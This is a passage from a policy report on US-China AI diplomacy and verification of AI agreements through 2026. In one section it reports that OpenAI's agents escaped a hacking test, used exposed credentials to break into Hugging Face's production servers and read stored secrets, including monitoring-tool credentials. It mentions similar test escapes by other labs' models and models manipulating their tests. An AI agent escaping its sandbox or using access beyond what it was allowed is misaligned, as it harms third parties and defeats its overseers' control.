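| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Several types of agreement, including limits on computing | Devices outside the chip and a neutral data centre | Political will, and secrecy about weapons |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Bans on large training runs and some research | Chip tracking and constant access for inspectors | No political will yet |
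| Shih and colleagues, 2026 | Shared safety commitments in the form of checkable claims | Oversight, proof and infrastructure | Methods vary in maturity, and need testing and official involvement |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Less mature layers could still be useful together. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of detecting a breach, all six would have an 88 percent chance. But a hidden data centre with unregistered chips would have none of the equipment in the first three layers. The other three would have only a 66 percent chance of detecting it, and less if the same secrecy could defeat them all.

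Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about technology and start from the kind of agreement that governments might want. They think countries could already verify a joint research project or another agreement to pool resources. Rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI in weapons would remain very difficult to verify, because the devices move around and armed forces will not open them to a rival. The Shenzhen pledge on human involvement in military decisions may therefore be among the hardest to check.

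The MIRI draft is the most demanding of these proposals. It would have a council led by the United States and China govern the system. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could leak secrets, impose costs on industry and give up America's lead. Their low limits are one response to training runs getting smaller, but would bring many ordinary university and company clusters under inspection. A system that thorough could also be abused. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate power, and recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

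Shih and colleagues offer their paper as an aid to dialogue and leave practical arrangements to further work with public authorities and industry. The paper's joint authorship matters because verification depends heavily on trust in the equipment. Neither government is likely to install a network tap that only the other side has examined. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could pursue research and development that both would trust. This work could begin before their governments agree on any limit.

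### What could start now

The methods that need the least new technology are also the ones that rely most on people.

| Method | When it might be ready | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Now | Protection and rewards for informants |
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Now | The host's permission |
| Checks on the location and users of exported chips | About a year | Official rules and more secure chips |
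| Network taps and similar devices | Several months to two years for a first version | Tests against state attackers, and installation at scale |
| Reliable checks on computing in data centres | A few years | Secure data centres that both countries trust |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | Trusted designs and enough new chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for frontier training | No firm date | Much greater speed |

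These estimates come mainly from researchers who want verification to succeed. Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers could design, build and deploy some devices outside the chip within several months, while Scher and Thiergart expect that it could take up to two years before anyone starts adding one kind of secure processor to existing chips. Current pilots are small. Amodo is testing network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A government-funded team is trying to fool racks of H100 servers at Lucid Computing, a startup, and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

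Until outside checks are ready, governments will depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace external verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The Washington think tank IFP urges the United States to speed up work on verification technology and calls on Congress to give the American testing center at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

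American and Chinese engineers could start by trying to defeat the same device on a small cluster that contains no secrets. Daley cites the precedent of the nuclear test ban, for which an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods. AI researchers have much less time. If algorithms improve threefold a year over the five years that Harack and colleagues estimate, a training run that needed 29,000 chips at the start will need about 120 at the end. An inspector would then be looking for a cluster not much bigger than a shipping container, and would probably find it only if someone had tracked the chips from the factory.

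## Rivalry, accidents and the return to talks, January 2025 to early September 2026

While researchers worked on these methods, the two governments had no official talks in which to use them. The Geneva dialogue met only once, in May 2024, and ended when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing. Diplomats and White House generalists had run the American side, so no agency with technical knowledge of frontier models, or authority over them, had much reason to keep the talks going.

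The new administration also saw little to talk about. On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The same day, DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched one of OpenAI's best on several reasoning tests and cost far less to use. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many in Washington concluded that the American lead was smaller than they had thought and that the country had to move faster. If Beijing thought the same way, the two countries were in Deadlock, with no restraint to negotiate.

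### The split in Paris

France hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series on February 10 and 11, 2025. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. He also warned them against technology deals with authoritarian governments, an obvious reference to China.

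China's signature is weak evidence that it would accept limits, because the statement dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and energy use, and imposed no duties on developers. The American refusal is more informative, because signing would have required almost nothing of the United States. Both countries had signed the equally undemanding Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

### Two plans in one week

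The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | American dominance in AI | Shared development, with help for poorer countries |
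| Who should write the rules | The United States and its allies | The United Nations, with the new organisation alongside it |
| Chips | Stricter enforcement of export controls | Wider access to computing |
| Safety | Government tests for national security risks | Risk testing, and sharing of information about threats |

Neither plan proposed talks between the two countries. They overlapped on testing, but the American plan also directed the government's testing center to examine whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions, which led to the "CCP alignment score." It also directed officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

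The proposed organisation could do little to verify a promise between the United States and China, because without US participation it would have no access to American laboratories.

### Busan

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, mainly to pause a trade war. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions AI once, when Xi listed it with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease as areas where cooperation looked promising. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) emphasizes Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and other critical minerals, and on retaliation against American chip companies. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. Neither leader announced a promise about AI.

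Busan mattered for AI mainly because of the trade truce. Each country had shown that it could hurt the other's industry, China by restricting rare earths and the United States by restricting chips. Either could bring its restrictions back, so officials had a reason to keep meeting. According to Asia Society, the later AI dialogue grew out of these trade negotiations, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became responsible for it, although the Treasury has little experience with AI. After Busan, Xi promoted the Shanghai organisation to other Asia-Pacific leaders at a summit that Trump did not stay for.

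### Several accounts of one summit

AI had become harder to leave off the agenda by the time Trump visited Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026. Anthropic's new Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and both governments had reason to worry about criminals or terrorists getting a similar model. Lawder reported for Reuters on the first day that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from such groups.

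Bessent gave that account, and added that maintaining the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* reports that he was "very satisfied" with how leading companies had released their models. He also wanted to take "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world". China had proposed an international organisation the previous summer partly to prevent this.

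Trump was vaguer. In a transcript published by Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), he said that he and Xi "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." Asked whether he meant biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he replied, "Could be."

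The official documents do not mention AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans and two new boards for trade and investment. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) also omits AI, as does the long *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

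On May 19, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no parallel statement at first. At the end of May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed only that the two countries would keep talking as the technology developed. "Guardrail conversations are productive between two strong countries", he said, according to The Daily Signal's *Hegseth* (2026), but added that America's job was also to run the fastest.

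Asia Society may read too much into the American silence when it treats it as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks. China's main accounts had also omitted AI, and Guo made his announcement five days after the leaders' talks, in answer to a journalist's question. The White House may have preferred to advertise aircraft and farm sales. Trump has often argued that whichever country leads in AI "wins", so a joint safety project with China was awkward for him to celebrate.

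Unlike the 2015 hacking pledge, the agreement to talk had no common text. An American official could expect a protocol against criminals and terrorists, while a Chinese official could expect a broad discussion of AI development and governance, and neither could have accused the other of a breach. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the leaders discussed the dialogue in May but did not formalise it.

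Meeting the American aim would also have required much more of China than of the United States. A developer can refuse to serve a suspicious customer if its model is closed, but not if the model's weights are open. A serious protocol would therefore have had to restrict open-weight releases, through which Chinese companies have gained many of their foreign users.

Opinion in Washington did not divide along party lines. Semafor found that some politicians distrusted China but saw value in a channel, while others feared a channel could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat who once worked at the State Department, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

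#### Who would do the talking

Even a willing government would have struggled to choose its delegation. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where few people both know how to test frontier models and have power over them. The American testing center cannot stop a model's release. It also lost a new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, when the White House pushed him out after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

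China's foreign ministry can discuss principles but cannot direct the security services, the industry ministry or the armed forces. Several Chinese research institutes test models but have no authority to negotiate. One of the most capable, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation in talks awkward.

The analysis is more persuasive about why talks might produce little than about why they stopped, since both governments have set up trade negotiations involving just as many rival agencies when their leaders wanted them.

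### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of the test environment, found exposed credentials and used them to break into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were trying to solve the tasks in the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

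For governments, the most important facts are who noticed the attack and when.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems | Does not notice |
| July 16 | Discloses that it has caught an attack by AI agents, source unknown | Contacts Hugging Face to ask whether it is affected |
| July 19 | | Detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
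| July 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already revoked the stolen credentials | Realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | | Tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it investigated the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. By then it had also reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI recognised its part nine days after the attack began, and only because it had asked Hugging Face for help with the credentials. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* includes that exchange.

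If the agents had broken into a Chinese government network instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to computers in the United States by July 16 and asked Washington for an explanation. American officials could honestly have replied that they knew of no such operation, because OpenAI didn't know either, but that answer would have sounded like a lie coming from a rival. An incident channel could have corrected the mistake on July 20 at the earliest, and only if OpenAI had told the US government promptly.

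A channel would also have to deal with false excuses, because a government that had ordered a hacking operation could claim that a laboratory had lost control of a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but the two companies could compare records and had little reason to suspect each other. A rival government would want to see the developer's logs before believing such a claim. An investigator would also need to know whether the agents had tampered with the evidence, because the agents in July had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

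OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze what happened, and they published their analysis on August 26 alongside OpenAI's own report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios, so the outside analysis probably could not settle whether the company should have prevented it. The analysis also did not cover the week in which OpenAI discovered its own role, and a foreign government would want answers on both points.

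Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches only on July 30. In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 also escaped from a tester's environment.

These accidents gave both governments a reason to talk that did not depend on trust. Neither gains when a laboratory loses control of its agents, and either could be the next victim. The closest precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but a naval crew could see which ship had hit it, and Hugging Face could not tell who had caused the damage it found. If a developer broke a promise to report accidents, its victim might never find out.

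The accidents also weakened the case for teaching American companies' practices to the rest of the world. Bessent had proposed this in May, when he was satisfied with how those companies handled their models, but by August three of them had admitted to breaking into other people's systems. Beijing could read about these failures in the newspapers, while similar Chinese reports go only to the authorities. Washington therefore stood to learn more than Beijing from an honest exchange, but could be less sure of getting one.

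### The distillation accusations

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. If x is a question and y is the stronger model's answer, training adjusts the weaker model to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

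−log p(y | x)

Here p is the probability that the weaker model would give the same answer. If training raises p from 0.01 to 0.5, the quantity falls from about 4.6 to 0.7. The developer gets examples of good answers that would otherwise take a great deal of computing and expert labour to produce, but it never gets the stronger model's parameters.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The United States complains that the Chinese companies distilled other companies' models without permission and in disguise. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that the agencies claim the companies sent requests through several channels to get around restrictions, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies alleged that the practice had gone on since at least late 2024,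 "likely with Chinese government awareness". Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, add that officials thought it also improved China's military and hacking capabilities.

China's commerce ministry called the charges "groundless" and a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In July Beijing had itself complained that American developers were training on Chinese models. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones.

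This reply does not answer the specific charge, since using a common technique can still break a company's terms of access. The American companies can also see the requests in their own records, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies listed which models each Chinese company had targeted and how it hid its requests. At least some of the copying therefore probably took place. Two further claims need more evidence. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop, but outsiders do not know how much of each model's training data came from American systems. And "awareness" is a weaker charge than direction or support, a difficulty that the 2015 hacking pledge also faced.

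The distillation dispute made an AI agreement less credible, even though neither government had promised anything about distillation, because it gave Washington a recent example of Chinese companies apparently evading rules while their government did nothing to stop them. It also made outside testing harder to negotiate, because an evaluator sends a model thousands of difficult questions and keeps the answers, which is also how distillation starts. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology.

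Bessent sounded less worried on the day of the accusation, when he told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distil our models, and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new abilities to copy. That would weaken the usual argument against a pause. But he probably overstates China's dependence, since its developers also do original research and could use a pause to catch up.

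The agencies' notice imposed no penalty, whereas Washington had sanctions ready in the hacking dispute of 2015. A proposal published by Just Security would add the companies to the trade blacklist and then impose financial sanctions. Beijing promised "resolute countermeasures" against any move to suppress its AI companies. Some Americans would object as well, since dozens of startups urged the Trump administration in July not to ban or strictly restrict foreign models.

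### Chips that did not arrive

Chip controls had helped to end the talks of 2024, but Trump was more flexible about the controls than Biden. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so one full allocation would be enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

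By July 2026 "very few" of these chips had reached China, according to an American trade official, and Chinese customs was blocking deliveries. On the flight home from Beijing, Trump first told reporters that the H200 had not come up, then said that it had. He said the Chinese "chose not to" buy it because "they want to try and develop their own". Beijing's suspicions about Nvidia's earlier H20 chip suggest that China had security as well as commercial reasons for not buying the H200.

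The refusal makes it less likely that China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for American chips. It would have little reason to make concessions for chips that it was turning away at the border, and Washington was still withholding the better ones. The distillation dispute did not lead either government to call off the dialogue they were planning for mid-September. An almost identical accusation in April had not stopped the Beijing summit. On September 9 the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the United States to stop "smearing China", and in the same reply called for the two countries to strengthen cooperation on AI.

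## The dispute over an unverified agreement, July to October 2026

Before the two governments met again, Americans and Chinese argued in public about what cooperation on AI could include. Neither country could check what the other's laboratories were doing. Some people thought a promise would still be useful, while others thought it would reward whichever side cheated.

### A letter and an essay

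In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about AI systems that help build their own successors. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the letter's warning of "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

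In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest what pacing might involve. Governments would first decide what level of automated AI research is dangerous. If companies passed that level, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist and Khan are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They still want to prepare for it, including by speeding up work on verification, because without preparation pacing will be impossible if it turns out to be necessary.

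On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic asked for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not propose to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan starts with evaluators inside each company and then moves to common limits among companies in democracies. In the last step, which concerns China, the United States and other democracies would seek whatever cooperation they could get from authoritarian governments, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei therefore treats verification in China as an unsolved problem, but the earlier steps can go ahead without a solution.

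Much of what Amodei proposes for China is meant to keep it behind. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he asked Washington to withhold powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants to prevent unauthorised distillation and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Yet he writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). In a television interview, he called a joint speed limit on AI progress a long-term goal that would be very difficult to reach.

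Amodei kept both aims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which summarises the last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also rejects a complete pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in measures that hold back cheaper Chinese rivals, and The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the first two steps would restrict Anthropic too, so commercial interest cannot explain the whole plan.

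### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, answered on Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. He contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when the United States could verify Soviet promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify", he said, so restraint would "hand the whole ball game to China".

Many in Washington agreed. Bessent had said on September 8 that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

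In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't slow down. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the two premises about China are less certain than Sacks made them sound.

Chinese officials had publicly rejected Amodei's terms, but those terms included keeping China behind, so the rejection is weak evidence of how they would answer an offer of equal limits. Bessent's remark was also about China's behaviour, so his answer might change if that behaviour did. The Center for American Progress makes this point but adds that he might oppose a pause whatever China did. The two governments may be in a stag hunt, each waiting for the other with little confidence that it will cooperate, or in Deadlock, each using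 the other as an excuse. A specific offer of equal limits would help to show which, because a government that wanted restraint would at least have a reason to discuss it.

A country with a lead can slow down for a while and stay ahead, although the lead limits how long. The claim that America can't slow down unless China does is therefore also too strong.

Sacks is mostly right about verification for promises about secret research or small training runs. He is less convincing about very large data centres, which satellites can find. The contrast with the Cold War is also too simple, since Bush and Gorbachev made their 1991 cuts to tactical nuclear weapons without inspectors. A promise to warn of an accident would also barely affect the American lead, and Sacks gave no reason to refuse it.

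### What Beijing rejects and what it might accept

Xi Jinping gave the most authoritative Chinese statement in July, at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 29 founding members. He said AI should remain "always under human control". According to Catherine Thorbecke in The Korea Times, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others'. These objections were aimed at American export controls and blacklists. Chinese officials have since repeated them, along with the call for human control.

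Beijing's reaction to Amodei was hostile. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China.

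These experts have a point. Amodei and Trump disagree about slowing down, but both want to stop China from catching up, and Amodei put that aim and his safety plan in the same essay. A Chinese official who read the essay accurately could conclude that the plan would preserve an American advantage. But the safety concern is not necessarily a pretext, since the plan would slow American companies first.

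Chinese leaders also worry about different dangers. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, published an article warning that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political security and attack its infrastructure. He singled out models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress suspects that the party fears an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one because it believes it has its own laboratories under control. If so, Beijing has a reason to want American developers to be careful, but less reason to restrain its own.

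*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains why a slowdown has limited appeal in China. Chinese developers also work on self-improving AI, but they have less computing power and think the point at which it might escape control is far off. Policymakers seem to agree, and are more concerned with supply chains and getting AI into ordinary use. They have little reason to delay progress over a crisis they do not expect soon. Chan, a fellow at Brookings, does see limited signs of more concern about large-scale dangers, particularly cyberattacks.

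Some other observers find room for agreement. The Greek news site enikos.gr, in *Κίνα*, relays two views from the Guardian. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was not receptive to a slowdown on American companies' terms and saw calls for one as an attempt to lock in the American lead. But Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, and pointed to China's new safety framework, which covers self-improving systems. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Zhuang and Matt Sheehan (2026), describes the mood in Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical rather than dismissive, much as in the United States.

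Beijing also indicated what it wanted from talks. Around the start of September, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions. The countries should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules bind its companies. The post raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of abilities that could cause serious harm.

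The first condition resembles a proposal by the Chinese scholar Liu Chong for a shared vocabulary of risks and responses. This would help because Chinese writers use several definitions of "loss of control". Without an agreed definition, if an American negotiator asked for limits on models that might escape human control, a Chinese negotiator might suspect that the limits would expand to cover any competitive Chinese model. Agreeing on a narrow definition would not require either side to trust the other.

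The Center for American Progress is too generous in thinking that the United States has already met most of the second condition. American authorities have delayed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the Chinese post asked Washington to publish the purpose, scope and rules of its system for identifying dangerous models, and the White House was keeping its framework secret. Chinese officials could see that Washington had restrained some American models, but not what rule it had applied or whether it would apply the same rule next time.

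### Safety without a bargain

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the two countries can agree on mutually binding rules for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce the dangers at home for its own security, whatever the other did. They would still talk, so that each could improve its own safety work and know roughly what the other was doing.

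One useful exchange would cover tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Knowing how to test for an ability can also help someone build it, so Sheehan wants officials to weigh the safety benefit against the added capability. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. China could in turn explain how it has run compulsory registration and testing without greatly slowing its industry.

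Sheehan expects a serious conversation to show whether the other side understands a danger and has worked on it, though he does not want officials to believe whatever they hear. Knowing this would help each government predict what the other might do. But a government can understand a danger very well and still create it. The Soviet scientists who secretly developed germ weapons, for example, knew more about them than almost anyone.

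Countries that act only out of self-interest will also skip some worthwhile measures. Suppose a safety measure costs a country 3 units and prevents 2 units of accident losses at home and 2 in the other country. Neither country will adopt it alone, because each would pay 3 to save 2. If both adopted it, each would pay 3 and save 4. Parallel action would not lead them to adopt it; only a reciprocal promise that both sides kept would.

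Talks could still help if they changed a government's estimate of the danger. If Beijing learned that the measure would prevent accidents worth 4 in China instead of 2, it would adopt the measure in its own interest. The Center for American Progress therefore wants American officials to begin by briefing the Chinese on the technical details of the Hugging Face attack and taking their questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks honestly showing China what American developers have observed is "a huge way" to influence it.

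Thorbecke hopes this kind of visibility would keep suspicion from becoming an excuse to race. She doesn't think Beijing needs much persuading about the risks of AI, and notes that the monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

However, visibility can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to neglect safety. Thorbecke mainly wants countries to see each other's precautions, but a test report that shows a country's precautions may also reveal its abilities.

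Sheehan and Thorbecke agree that safety measures should not be traded for other concessions. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered them only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that adopts safety measures reluctantly will carry them out badly. This is sensible advice for testing and research, where effort is hard to observe. Applying it to limits on development would sacrifice much more, because China may accept those limits only if it gets something in return.

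### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman wants an agreement with more force. She thinks that negotiating a permanent speed limit is unrealistic and that the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs. When these appeared and safeguards were falling behind, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Her possible signs include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
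- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of chips
- practices that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

This would avoid a dispute over how fast AI should develop in ordinary times and limit the promise to dangers that threaten both countries. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

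But outsiders would struggle to see most of these signs. They might notice a large increase in chips or test an open-weight model after its release. The other signs appear mainly in a company's internal records, and a government that did not want to slow down could fail to report them. The agreement would therefore need almost as much verification as an ordinary promise, even though it might need less trust.

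There would also have to be some penalty for a breach. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering whose work suggests one possibility. The task force sends evaluators to its members and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat customers in those countries more cautiously, which can hurt a country without any court's involvement. But the evaluators need the country's cooperation, and the task force has never listed the United States or China.

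The brakes would also probably force American developers to slow down first, because they would reach each warning sign before Chinese developers did. If the pause lasted as long as the American lead, China would catch up, which might appeal to Beijing but would not appeal to Washington.

### What an American lead changes

In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna estimated the American lead at three to six months. The table uses the higher figure and measures progress in months at today's speed, so the United States starts at 0 and China at −6. It assumes that both countries follow whatever rule applies to them.

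| Rule for one year | United States at the end | China at the end | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the United States slows, to half speed | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both slow to half speed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither may go beyond level 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A speed limit like the one Amodei described would preserve the American lead. Measured in time, the lead would even grow, because China at half speed would need 12 months instead of six to reach the American level. A ceiling on ability would let China catch up. Both rules would slow the United States, but Washington would prefer the speed limit and Beijing the ceiling.

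The second row also shows how much the United States could do alone. By the end of the year, it would have delayed its progress by six months and used up its whole lead. These figures assume that Chinese progress does not depend on distilling American models. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so he needs either China's cooperation or a much longer lead. Chip controls might provide the longer lead, and Fist and colleagues recommend extending it partly to gain time and bargaining power.

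A lead makes an unverified promise safer for Washington as well, because it partly substitutes for good verification. Suppose both countries agreed to stop and China secretly continued. With a six-month lead, the United States would still be ahead if it discovered the breach within six months. A three-month lead would give it half as long.

China has no such margin, because an American breach would put it further behind. It also gains less if both sides keep their word. In the repeated game between two states, mutual restraint was worth 3 a year to each, and a patient government (d = 0.8) kept its promise only if the chance of being caught breaking it was at least 25 percent. If restraint is worth only 2 to Beijing because it locks in second place, that chance must be at least 75 percent. So a larger lead would make Washington more comfortable, but it would also have to watch China more closely.

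The American advantage in computing power is larger still. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. A freeze would preserve this five-to-one ratio. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and wants the democracies not to squander their advantage in it. China would have to accept the gap or insist that any freeze come later.

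Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will refuse a deal that leaves it permanently second, but he wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" so that China accepts a mutual deal on pacing. That might change Beijing's calculation, but China can retaliate. Chan told NDTV that Beijing could restrict rare earths and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. A threat might also produce a grudging promise that China would have a strong incentive to break secretly once the pressure eased.

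A long lead may also make the United States less interested in restraint, since racing looks less dangerous to a country that expects to win. Trump made this argument when he claimed that the United States was "leading China, and all others". Washington is most likely to accept limits if it fears losing control of its own systems more than it fears losing the lead, and one fear does not necessarily grow with the other.

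### Which promises could go unchecked

#### Measures each side wants anyway

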